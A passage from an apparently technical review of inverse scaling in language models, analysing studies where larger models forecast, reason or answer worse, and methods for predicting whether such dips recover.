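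Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by an index that combines many benchmark scores, then correlated that ranking with forecasting accuracy. The correlation fell from +0.67 at the shortest of seven horizons to −0.42 at the longest (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02), where more capable models tended to forecast worse.

At the longest horizon, the correlation was negative for the four quantities that often fall (treasury, territory, population and number of cities). It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for an overall score that rarely does. Much of the negative correlation comes from the treasury, which fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. The correlation for the other three was −0.26, which could easily arise by chance.

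To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics. They gave each model 60 days of accelerating case counts, as bare numbers, and had it forecast up to 210 days ahead. A public-health intervention later cut transmission, and cases fell. Across 27 models, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. In control series that grew linearly before dropping, it was +0.61 across 30 models. An appendix describes the control correlation as null, which conflicts with that figure, but neither result shows accuracy falling as capability rises.

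A sudden drop alone therefore doesn't make capable models forecast worse. But growth eventually broke in every epidemic, and the researchers tested no series that kept accelerating, so high forecasts tended to score badly at long horizons. They also chose their real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because the trend had broken, and found correlations of −0.54, −0.67 and −0.59.

Their measles data are the best evidence against this objection, because they cover every usable season in each US state from 1928 to 1962, 1,339 series in all. The correlation was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.42 at 16 weeks. The long-range result is fragile, though. On a slightly different set of models, leaving out three from the company Mistral weakened it from −0.40 to −0.20. Adding a sentence that identified the numbers as cases of a communicable disease weakened the 20-week correlation from −0.50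 to −0.08.

### Overcommitment to a trend

Merrill and colleagues reject the explanation that an easier task distracts the models, because the trend is relevant information and, in the simulated epidemics, the only data the models see. They think more capable models detect the growth more precisely and extend it further, which they call overcommitment.

On the four quantities that often fall, greater capability went with a more accurate 90th-percentile forecast at the shortest horizon (correlation +0.78) but a less accurate one at the longest (−0.57). The correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. The penalty on the 90th percentile is a tenth of its distance from the outcome when the outcome is lower and nine-tenths when it is higher, so a 90th percentile set far too high can still score badly.

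| Outcome | Penalty if the 90th percentile is 1,000 | Penalty if it is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases (growth breaks) | 90 | 990 |
| 12,000 cases (growth continues) | 9,900 | 1,800 |

The higher forecast's loss is 900 larger than the lower one's when growth breaks and 8,100 smaller when growth continues. The higher forecast is therefore better whenever growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing, but it will look worse in any set of series where growth always breaks.

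Ignorance is not the main cause of these errors either. Four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about past hyperinflations. Yet naming the country and period did not improve the more capable models' forecasts relative to the others'. When forecasting late-1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

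More capable models gave wider ranges, although "overcommitment" could suggest that their ranges were too narrow. Outcomes also fell below their 90th percentiles at closer to the correct rate of 90%. On measles at 16 weeks, outcomes fell below the average model's 90th percentile only 21% of the time, so that percentile was usually too low. More capable models set it too low less often, but some of their forecasts were far too high. At 20 weeks, five models had average errors above 100,000 cases, so a few absurd forecasts can determine a model's place in the ranking.

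### Llama with 70 and 405 billion parameters

The capability index reflects training data and fine-tuning as well as model size. To separate these factors, Merrill and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 at two sizes, before and after its developers fine-tuned it into an assistant. They gave each version lists of numbers from 100 epidemics and 100 straight-line series that never broke, and had it continue each list ten times.

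| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 405B, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B, fine-tuned | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

*CRPS at 210 days, lower is better, from Merrill and colleagues. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series.*

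The larger base model did worse than the smaller one on epidemics and slightly better on straight lines, which is the study's best evidence about scale itself. Fine-tuning worsened performance far more than the increase in size did, especially in the larger model. The largest errors come from impossible forecasts, since the simulated populations never exceeded a million people, but the models' input gave no indication of population size. Fine-tuned assistants seldom have to continue bare numbers, which may have contributed to their errors, but the same format caused little trouble on straight lines. The study tested only two sizes, so it shows a decline that lasts up to 405 billion parameters but not whether performance would recover in larger models.

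### The same forecasts under a threshold score

Merrill and colleagues then converted the percentile forecasts into probabilities that a quantity would exceed a set level, and graded those with the Brier score. On the four quantities that often fall, the correlation with capability changed from −0.51 to +0.50, although the forecasts were the same. They repeated this for measles at nine levels spread across the range of actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at all nine.

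Both results can be true because CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible level, including levels far above the actual outcome. If a model places its 90th percentile at ten million cases and the outcome is 500, it is penalized at every level in between. A test at one realistic level misses nearly all of that penalty. The more capable models were better at judging whether an outbreak would pass a given size and worse at setting an upper bound on how large it might become. A hospital that opens an extra ward at 500 cases needs the first skill, and an insurer setting aside money for the worst case needs the second.

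### Questions about images

The vision-language study by Saxena and colleagues uses questions with clear right answers, so extreme errors can't dominate the scores. The larger model scored higher in 74.8% of their 10,434 comparisons. It lost by at least five questions in 375 of them, but many of those losses are small enough to be noise. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only 16 of the losses remained significant, compared with 2,478 of the larger model's wins. When they re-ran six of the strongest cases on different hardware with the original prompts, the smaller model's lead changed by as many as 11 questions.

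In one of the strongest cases, the task is to choose the piece that fits the missing corner of a picture. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, and one with 30 billion scored 60%. But the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is arguably the smaller of the two. If we count only pairs in which the larger model uses at least twice as many parameters at a time as the smaller one, 239 cases remain. In one of these, the task is to pick the real photograph out of four images. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 20 more of the 132 questions correctly than a 235-billion-parameter one, which uses 22 billion at a time.

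Saxena and colleagues then told both models to reason step by step in all 375 cases. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 of them (25.6%). The larger model led by that much in 101, and neither did in the remaining 178. Some of these gaps would have closed under any new prompt, because the researchers had selected cases in which the smaller model did well.

The decline persisted in 42% of cases on BLINK, a test of visual perception, but in only 8% on the main set of university-level questions. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that reasoning may help more when a model has recognised what is in the image and has to work out what follows. On the real-photograph questions, the smaller Qwen model kept a lead of 16.

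Few of these declines continue across a whole family. In 87% of the affected combinations of family and question type, accuracy rose at some size increases and fell at others. InternVL's eight models scored between 28% and 62% on one engineering topic, and the smallest and largest both scored 28%, but the topic had only 29 questions. Such curves give a forecaster reason to distrust a comparison between two neighbouring sizes, but much less reason to expect the next model to be worse.

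### Shorter answers

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, published in April 2026, attributes a similar reversal to large models' long answers. It tested three small and four large models on the 115 problems where small models had beaten large ones. One prompt set no length limit, and another limited answers to 50 words on mathematics and 10 words on reading comprehension.

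| Source of the problems | Small models' lead, open length | Small models' lead, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 115 | 44.2 | 14.8 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 27.3 | −15.9 |

*Percentage points; a negative figure means that the large models led.*

The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. The small models still led across all 115 problems. The ranking reversed on only two of the five sources, which supplied 24 of the problems.

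Choosing problems on which small models had outscored large ones exaggerates the effect. The paper calls its two-thirds reduction an upper bound for a different reason, namely that it picked large models partly for their tendency to overelaborate. Its figures suggest that the choice of small models mattered more. The three small models in the experiment scored 84.4% with open length, while small models in the full study averaged 66.1% on the same problems. The large models scored 40.2%, close to their full-study average of 41.5%.

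Selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the effect differed so much between the two groups and between the sources. A run on all 1,485 problems would show how much of the effect remains without selection. The large models gained about 30 problems out of 115, and a fall of 2.2 percentage points on the other 1,370 would cancel that gain. Without that run, the experiment shows that short answers help large models on problems they had failed, but not that they help overall.

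### Longer thinking

Gema and colleagues added irrelevant material to simple counting questions and varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they told the model how hard to think and gave it a token budget. In the other, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning length and sorted them from shortest to longest reasoning.

| Model and irrelevant material | Prompt sets the length | Model chooses the length |
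|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, numbers | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| Claude Opus 4, Python code | Nearly 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| DeepSeek R1, five numerical distractions | No such fall | 70% to 30% |
| o3, numbers | Steady | Slight fall |

*Change in accuracy from the shortest reasoning to the longest, from Gema and colleagues.*

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, but its decline is the hardest to interpret. A confused model may reason for longer, so its errors could be causing the longer reasoning. That would explain why R1's accuracy held up when the prompt set the reasoning length. Claude Opus 4's decline is better evidence that extra reasoning lowers accuracy, because the researchers set the reasoning budget and used the same questions at every budget.

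In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details, which suggests how the decline happens. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 example students with their actual grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, the same model's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning budget grew, so even a decline with more thinking time can be temporary.

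The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on ordinary tests often rises with reasoning length and then falls. The drop can be small. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 peaked at 55.6% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, after 10,000 tokens and scored 53.1% after 16,000. The difference is about five of the test's 198 questions.

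*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the loss from the best point in each attempt. It finds that point by checking the answers, so chance variation inflates the measured loss.

Another explanation is that hard questions take longer. Many studies plot accuracy among the attempts that are still running at each length. Suppose four attempts are under way and three currently have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining attempts drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, split the change in such a curve between lengths $T$ and $T'$ into two parts:

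$$M(T')-M(T)=\text{change in the continuing attempts' answers}+\text{change in which attempts remain}$$

The experiments measured how better answers and the removal of finished attempts each changed accuracy among unfinished attempts. They covered six models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems. For a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, this accuracy fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Better answers raised it by 20.0 points, while the removal of finished attempts lowered it by 24.4. Wherever the curve fell in these experiments, the removal of finished attempts accounted for the fall.

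Zhou and colleagues tested how often a model abandons a correct answer. They took 379 moments when a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, but the model kept the correct answer in all four continuations from 348 of those moments. Always stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

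This explains many published curves but not Claude Opus 4's result, because Gema and colleagues included every question at each budget. The mathematics problems also had no deliberate distractions. When long reasoning causes errors, researchers disagree about why. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the errors to the model's limited capacity for attention, in contrast to an account in which mistakes accumulate step by step, faster when the steps are hard.

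Results for models released in 2026 are mixed. Qwen3.5-2B, the newest model Zhou and colleagues tested, showed no decline, and accuracy among its unfinished attempts rose by 7.1 points. When Merrill and colleagues turned on extended thinking for three strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the models' long-range measles forecasts barely changed. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations but hurt on some questions involving trick wording and simple physics. None of these results shows whether the counting questions would still mislead the strongest current models.

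### More false answers in a new release

In April 2025 OpenAI reported a decline between releases. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes the models' tests and risks, includes PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures. A hallucination here is a false answer that the model presents as fact.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (earlier release) | 47 | 16 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 |
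| o4-mini | 36 | 48 |

*PersonQA results in per cent, from OpenAI's system card.*

According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims than o1, so it gets more right and more wrong. Its rate of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its hallucination rate was 17 points higher. If a correct answer adds one point to a model's score, o3 scores higher than o1 as long as a hallucination subtracts less than about 0.7. o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, which OpenAI attributed to smaller models having less world knowledge.

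On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% correct and 75% wrong, according to the GPT-5 system card. The small reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got 22% correct and only 26% wrong. Its error rate was lower because it declined to answer about half the questions, rather than because its knowledge had improved. OpenAI researchers have argued that training and tests encourage guessing when they give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

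The larger models changed less. In the GPT-5 card, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA is 46% for o3 and 40% for GPT-5's main reasoning model. GPT-5's rate is below the 44% reported for o1 in the April card, but the difference is too small to establish a full recovery, because OpenAI's figures for o3 and o4-mini moved by four or five points between the two cards.

### What removes each decline

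| Decline | More scale | Different prompt | Different training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of growth that breaks | No recovery in the models tested | Naming the data helps on COVID-19, housing and measles, but not hyperinflation | Llama did less badly before fine-tuning |
| Image questions | The largest model usually beats the smallest | Step-by-step reasoning ended 279 of 375 cases | Not tested |
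| Problems that small models won | No recovery up to 405B | Short answers cut the gap by two-thirds | Not tested |
| Counting with irrelevant material | Not tested separately | Less reasoning restores accuracy | o3 was steadier, for unknown reasons |
| False answers from o3 and o4-mini | Not tested separately | Not compared here | GPT-5 gave fewer |

Nothing tried so far has removed the decline on hyperinflation or in the 96 remaining image cases, although researchers have tried only one alternative prompt for the images.

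If a prompt reverses a decline in performance, whether the decline was a loss of capability depends on what the prompt supplies. For example, an instruction to answer in under 50 words gives no information about how to solve an arithmetic problem. If a network reliably solves the problem with that instruction but not without it, it already had the necessary knowledge and was using it badly.

The worked examples that Gema and colleagues added included students' grades, which show how much study hours matter. The improved predictions therefore don't prove that the model could have weighed the facts correctly without the examples. Similarly, naming a country and a start date may have let models recall that country's actual COVID-19 case counts from their training text.

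A prompt can also supply judgement that the model lacks. Short answers slightly widened the gap on BoolQ, and step-by-step reasoning lowered the smaller model's accuracy in 251 of the 375 image cases, so someone has to know which instruction suits which question. A tester who chooses the instruction after seeing the model's mistakes has done part of the task for it, and a user who doesn't know which instruction to choose still gets the wrong answer. Then the model may still have the skill the question was meant to test, but it lacks the ability to choose a suitable approach, which is also a capability.

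A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by choosing one instruction in advance and applying it to every question, including those the larger model already answered correctly. If the larger model then outscores the smaller one overall, the ordinary prompt understated its ability. If it gains on some questions but loses on as many others, the instruction has only changed which questions it gets wrong.

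## Ways to forecast what follows a dip

Once a researcher has confirmed that a score falls as models grow, the simplest way to forecast a larger model's score is to extend the curve, but PaLM's results show that such forecasts can be badly wrong. On five of the prize tasks scored by accuracy, PaLM's score was still falling between 8 and 62 billion parameters. The table gives three forecasts of the largest model's score based on the three smaller models. The first assumes no change from 62 billion parameters, the second extends a straight line through the last two scores, and the third fits a quadratic curve to all three.

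| Task | No change | Straight line | Quadratic | Actual score at 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 31.0 | 28.5 | 47.1 | 40.2 |
| NeQA | 29.0 | 11.7 | −8.2 | 40.0 |
| Sig Figs | 26.8 | 15.8 | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Into the Unknown | 36.0 | 22.4 | 9.6 | 36.7 |
| Redefine | 56.7 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 44.1 |
| Average error | 13.3 | 20.6 | 27.5 | |

*Accuracy in per cent, calculated from the standard-prompt scores of Wei and colleagues. The sizes are treated as evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which they nearly are.*

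Assuming no change worked best, although it missed by 33 points on Sig Figs. The quadratic correctly predicted an upturn on Memo Trap but predicted a negative score on NeQA. Five tasks and one model family are too little evidence to rank these methods in general, but a more elaborate method should at least beat the assumption that nothing will change.

### Curves that can turn

The usual scaling formulas cannot predict a recovery because their slopes never change sign. A power law such as $a+bx^{-c}$ has the slope $-bcx^{-c-1}$, which has the same sign at every scale, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between a floor and a ceiling, also either only rises or only falls. Either formula, fitted to a falling score, will predict a further fall or a levelling off.

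Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can turn. It joins several power laws smoothly at points called breaks. With one break, the formula is

$$y=a+\frac{b}{x^{c_0}}\Big[1+(x/d_1)^{1/f_1}\Big]^{-c_1f_1}$$

Here $y$ is the score and $x$ is the scale. The bracket is close to 1 when $x$ is well below $d_1$. When $x$ is well above $d_1$, the bracket changes the exponent of the power law from $-c_0$ to $-(c_0+c_1)$, which can turn a fall into a rise. The constant $f_1$ sets how gradual the change is. Each further break multiplies the second term by another bracket with its own constants.

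To test the formula, Caballero and colleagues fitted it to results at smaller scales and compared its forecasts with results at larger ones. Compared with four older formulas, it gave the best forecast on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. On one bird-recognition test, its typical error was about 2% of the true value, compared with about 9% for the standard power law. But most of these curves improve throughout, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the formula predicts recoveries. Most of the plots also cover the region around a single break, so the fitted points are already near that break.

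An invented family of models shows why that matters. Its accuracy starts at 60% and falls by about 11% of its value with each tenfold increase in size. The last two columns add a break at 1,000 billion parameters, after which accuracy rises.

| Parameters (billions) | No break | Gradual break | Sharp break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.5 |
| 100 | 47.7 | 48.8 | 47.7 |
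| 10,000 | 37.9 | 68.9 | 67.3 |

*Calculated from the formula with a = 0, b = 60, c₀ = 0.05 and, where there is a break, c₁ = −0.25. The constant f₁ is 1 for the gradual break and 0.25 for the sharp one.*

At 100 billion parameters, the gradual break has raised the score by 1.1 points, less than the standard error on a test of 1,000 questions, and the sharp break has raised it by less than a thousandth of a point. A formula that can represent the turn therefore fits these scores no better than one that can't, and the scores can't be used to predict where the turn will be. A formula with one break also has six constants to estimate from only four sizes of PaLM.

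Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the approach to several quantities that vary at once, such as model size, training data and learning rate. This formula gave the best forecast on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language measures. It also restricts how a curve can turn. In their experiments, every turn looked like the sum of a force that improves performance and another that worsens it. The simplest version is

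$$y=bx^{-c}+gx^{h}$$

If $y$ is accuracy, the falling term might stand for a fading advantage and the rising term for a growing skill. Both are present at every scale, so on a logarithmic axis the fall always slows before it reverses, which forecasters could look for. However, the turns in question came from overfitting and from training settings such as the learning rate, not from tasks on which larger models did worse. PaLM's Sig Figs scores went from 40.8 to 37.8 to 26.8, so the fall steepened just before the score jumped to 59.9. With 20,897 questions in that task, sampling error can't explain the pattern, though an unusual training run might. A slowing fall also doesn't prove that a recovery is coming, because the scores can level off instead.

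Caballero and colleagues also tested how close to a turn the data must come for their formula to predict it. On an artificial task where networks make no visible progress for several hundred training steps and then improve quickly, the formula predicted the improvement, but each fitted point was the average of more than 100 training runs. Even with noiseless data generated from the formula itself, the forecast succeeded only if the fitted points came close enough to the turn. Averaging many runs can therefore reveal a faint trace of a coming turn, but training a frontier model a hundred times is impractical.

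Extrapolation is uncertain even when a curve doesn't turn. Lourie and colleagues fitted the ordinary scaling law for loss to separate samples of 128 small training runs. The fits agreed near the data but diverged farther away because small sampling errors grew with distance. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) objects that most methods produce a single best-fit curve. A forecaster should at least report the range of curves that fit about equally well. For a short falling curve, that range will often include both temporary and lasting dips.

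### A forecaster that learns from finished curves

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) forecast scores with a neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves from models with up to 1 billion parameters. Its inputs are a model's scores from the first fifth of a training run and the probabilities the model gave to a large sample of tokens. From these, it predicts a range of scores for each later point in the run.

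The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points on runs not used to train it, compared with 3.6 for a sigmoid that relates accuracy to loss, even though the sigmoid was given the true future loss. The network's 80% ranges contained the actual score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow.

Hu and colleagues gave the broken scaling law the true future loss as well. The law's ability to bend did not reliably make it more accurate than the sigmoid, which it beat on only four of ten standard tests. Both formulas made errors about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

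Of these methods, the learned forecaster is most like a parent who knows that a child's "goed" will pass, because it relies on how earlier curves ended. But it can only learn about recoveries that appear in its training curves. The upturns on PaLM all came above 8 billion parameters, and the network learned from far smaller models. Its low average error also includes many tasks that improve steadily, so it doesn't show how often the network would correctly predict a change in direction. The network also needs data from the start of a model's training, so it can't forecast the performance of a model whose training hasn't begun.

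### Separating easy questions from hard ones

A total can conceal parts that are moving in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used this to forecast sudden improvements on multiple-choice tests where scores had been flat for a long time. They evaluated 56 models from many families and proceeded as follows:

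1. They scored each answer by $-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options. An even guess among four options scores −0.56, and a confident correct answer scores close to 0.
2. They chose a threshold of training computation at which accuracy began to rise sharply, and set aside every model above it.
3. They ranked the questions by the average score of the remaining, smaller models and divided them into three equal groups.
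4. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using a polynomial of degree 5 for the easy questions and degree 2 for the hard ones.
5. They extended both curves past the threshold, averaged them, and converted the result into accuracy using the relation between the two measures in the smaller models.

Below the threshold, performance on hard questions fell and then began to rise, while performance on easy questions rose and then fell. These changes roughly cancelled out, so overall performance stayed flat. Near the threshold, performance on easy questions began to rise again, and with both groups improving, overall performance rose quickly.

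On MMLU, a large test of academic subjects, the method predicted the coming rise, but an ordinary sigmoid did not. On arithmetic, the sigmoid did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. On a test of analogies, the most relevant case for forecasting dips, overall accuracy was falling slightly before the threshold. The sigmoid predicted a flat line, while the method predicted a recovery but somewhat overestimated its strength. Wu and Lo show these results as plots and give no error figures, so it is hard to say how much better the method is.

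The test was also easier than a real forecast. The researchers identified the threshold from the accuracy of all the models, including the larger ones, so they already knew a rise was coming and roughly where. Cutting off the data earlier, at up to 2.5 times less computation, usually gave a similar forecast, but the main version's MMLU forecast was poor at one of the two earlier cutoffs.

The degree of the polynomial matters more. Forecasts were poor with degree 7 on easy questions and degrees 4 and 6 on hard ones, and degree 3 failed on the easy questions in a Persian-language test. Wu and Lo chose the degrees based on shapes they had already seen. A quadratic fitted to a slowing fall must eventually turn upward, so the method would tend to predict recovery even for a score that was going to level off.

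The method has other limits. When Wu and Lo used accuracy instead of their continuous score, performance on the hard questions no longer followed a clear U. Small models got nearly all of these questions wrong, so accuracy didn't show when they became less confident in the wrong answers. On three tests where performance improved steadily with scale, easy and hard questions showed no opposing trends. For a task in which models had to unscramble a word and write it out, Wu and Lo found no continuous measure that both separated easy from hard questions and tracked the number of exact answers.

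Part of the contrast between easy and hard questions may also come from how the questions are sorted. Suppose no model can do better than chance. The smallest divides its probability evenly among four options and scores −0.56 on every question. A medium model puts 70% on one option at random, scoring −0.09 when that option is correct and −0.81 when it isn't. If a third model divides its probability evenly again, scores will rise and then fall on the "easy" questions, where the medium model happened to be right, and fall and then rise on the "hard" ones, even though the models are equally unskilled. Several of Wu and Lo's example questions follow this pattern, with a 160-million-parameter model much more confident than both its smaller and larger relatives. Ranking the questions with half of the models and plotting the other half would reduce the problem, provided that models from the same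 family were kept in the same half.

Even so, splitting the score by groups of questions is worth trying when performance on a task is falling. If one group's score has already started to rise and the rise passes that check, the total score may soon rise too.

### Plotting skill against loss

A curve of capability against model size has few points because each size requires a separate training run. Lourie and colleagues build on the finding that models trained on the same data reach similar capabilities when they reach the same loss. If that also holds for a skill that is getting worse, a researcher can plot every checkpoint of every model on one curve against loss. Eight models with eight checkpoints each would give 64 points instead of eight, though neighbouring checkpoints are not independent.

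Plotting scores against loss would also help clarify what causes a fall. PaLM's smallest model had fewer parameters and much less training than the next one, and loss reflects both. Michaelov and Bergen found that Memo Trap scores fell faster during training in larger Pythia models. Size itself may be harmful, or larger models may only reach low loss sooner. If the scores from all eight sizes lay on one curve against loss, the difference in how quickly they reach low loss would be enough to explain the result.

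The evidence that equal loss gives equal scores comes from skills that improve. Lourie and colleagues compared two network designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and on several tasks that small models can learn, all the points followed a common trend. *LLMs on the Line* found that replacing the transformer with a very different design made little difference if the training data stayed the same. Neither study shows that equal loss gives equal scores during a dip. Huang and colleagues found that narrow networks could not learn rare tasks that wider ones learned, so size may affect scores in ways that average loss does not reflect.

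Changing the training data breaks the correspondence between loss and skill, so the method works within a family like Pythia, whose models all trained on the same text, but not across most released models. It also can't predict how a skill will behave below the lowest loss reached so far, even if a scaling law accurately predicts the next model's loss.

Average loss also discards information. Hu and colleagues found that their forecaster did worse on eight of ten tests when given past scores and average probabilities than when given past scores alone. The full version, which used the individual token probabilities, did better than both. However, those runs used many different training datasets, and average loss should be least reliable when the datasets differ.

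### Forecasting the best attainable score

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how high a score developers can reach, for a given amount of training computation, after fine-tuning. They collected results from thousands of models on six tests and estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of computation stay below. They modeled this boundary as a sigmoid constrained never to fall as computation increases.

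The boundary is meant to lie above 98% of models. The researchers fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, more new models than expected exceeded it because training methods were improving. These results are useful for planning, but the new models covered the same range of computation as the old ones, so the comparison did not test whether the boundary extends to larger models.

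The boundary hides dips in several ways. Suppose a typical model scores 60% at one level of computation and 45% at ten times that level, while the best few score 70% and 75%. The boundary rises even though most developers' models got worse. It also hides a dip in one family as long as another family does well. If fine-tuning repairs a dip, the boundary shows only the repaired models. Even if the best attainable score fell, the constrained sigmoid could only flatten, not decline.

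Zhang and colleagues found that larger models scored lower than smaller ones more often among base models than among the best fine-tuned models. Their boundary can therefore help a developer judge whether a good score is possible at a given scale, but it is unsuitable for predicting how the next model in a particular family will perform.

The estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model on the mathematics test rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, with no increase in model size. A developer who wants to end a dip may therefore get further by changing the training than by waiting for a larger model.

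### A base rate from the prize tasks

When a curve gives no clear sign of what comes next, a forecaster can ask how often similar dips have ended. By Wei and colleagues' labels, 7 of the 11 prize tasks were no longer inverse once they included the largest PaLM model. Suppose that, before seeing any results, the forecaster considers every possible recovery rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After $k$ recoveries in $n$ tasks, the probability that the next one recovers is

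$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With 7 out of 11, this gives 8/13, or 62%. But "no longer inverse" includes tasks on which the largest model still did worse than the smallest. Counting only tasks on which the largest model at least matched the smallest removes Memo Trap, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction, and lowers the forecast to 5/13, or 38%.

| What counts as a recovery | Tasks | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
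| No longer inverse at 540B | 7 of 11 | 62% |
| Also back at the smallest model's level | 4 of 11 | 38% |
| The same, counting NeQA as not fully recovered | 3 of 11 | 31% |
| Full return, among the ten tasks that dipped on PaLM | 2 of 10 | 25% |

NeQA is doubtful because its remaining gap of 3.7 points is within sampling error. The last row also leaves out Repetitive Algebra, which improved at every size of PaLM and so had no dip to recover from. Changing only the definition of recovery moves the forecast from 62% to 25%, so a forecaster should choose a definition before giving a number.

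Eleven tasks are also too few for a precise forecast. The 95% range for the underlying recovery rate is 35% to 85% for the 62% forecast, and 15% to 65% for the 38% forecast. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the tasks were independent. All the results come from the same four PaLM networks, so one unusual training run could have affected many tasks at once.

The contest's task selection biases the rate in both directions. It left out dips that had already ended, which makes the rate too low for dips in general. Some declines may also have been partly due to chance on GPT-3 and likely to shrink on any new model family, which would make the rate too high, though McKenzie and colleagues limited this problem by testing other families. The rate also applies only to a specific increase in scale, to a model with 4.5 times the computation of any in the contest. A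 forecast for a slightly larger model should be lower, and one for a model a thousand times larger should probably be higher.

Later studies don't provide a better sample. Merrill and colleagues report that the decline they found in forecasting growth has not ended in the most capable models. Counting it as a twelfth task that failed to recover would lower the estimate from 62% to 57%, but they found no decline under their other scoring rule. Saxena and colleagues found that the curves for 87% of 171 combinations of model family and image task changed direction. That figure includes curves that rose before they fell, and curves from small tests can change direction by chance, so it isn't a recovery rate.

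### Why a worked example was weak evidence

A forecaster could try to adjust the base rate for a specific task by testing whether a solved example in the prompt raises the score. If it does, the model seems to have the skill already, and a larger model might show it without help.

The Inverse Scaling Prize tasks give little support for treating improvement from an example in the prompt as a sign that a dip will recover. Under the standard prompt, four tasks still showed inverse scaling at 540 billion parameters, and the largest model improved on all four when its prompt included one randomly chosen example. Because the improvement appeared in every case where the dip persisted, it can't do much to identify the dips that will recover.

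A forecaster with only the smaller models would have fared no better. At 62 billion parameters, an example improved performance on 5 of the 7 tasks that were no longer inverse at 540 billion, and on 3 of the 4 that were. To update the forecast, multiply the odds of recovery by the ratio of these two rates:

$$\frac{8}{5}\times\frac{5/7}{3/4}\approx 1.52$$

Odds of 1.52 to 1 are a probability of 60%, so a positive result would have changed the forecast from 62% to 60%.

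### What to measure next

A measurement is worth making if its result would probably differ between temporary and lasting dips. Suppose the starting forecast is a 38% chance of recovery, and a test is positive for 80% of recovering tasks and 20% of persistent ones. A positive result would raise the forecast to 71%, and a negative one would lower it to 13%. No one has measured these rates for the tests below, so the table shows only whether each result should raise or lower the forecast.

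| Measurement | Result that favours recovery | Result that favours persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on component skills | The skill the model lacks is improving with size, even though the total is falling | That skill stays at chance in every model |
| Saved checkpoints | The score turns upward late in the largest model's training | The largest model falls fastest and is still falling at the end |
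| A changed prompt | One prompt, chosen in advance, helps larger models more than smaller ones | The prompt helps all sizes equally or not at all |
| A changed data mix | A few more relevant examples turn the curve upward, and fewer are enough in larger models | The score stays low even with many more examples |
| A larger model | It clearly beats the previous largest model | It scores the same or lower |

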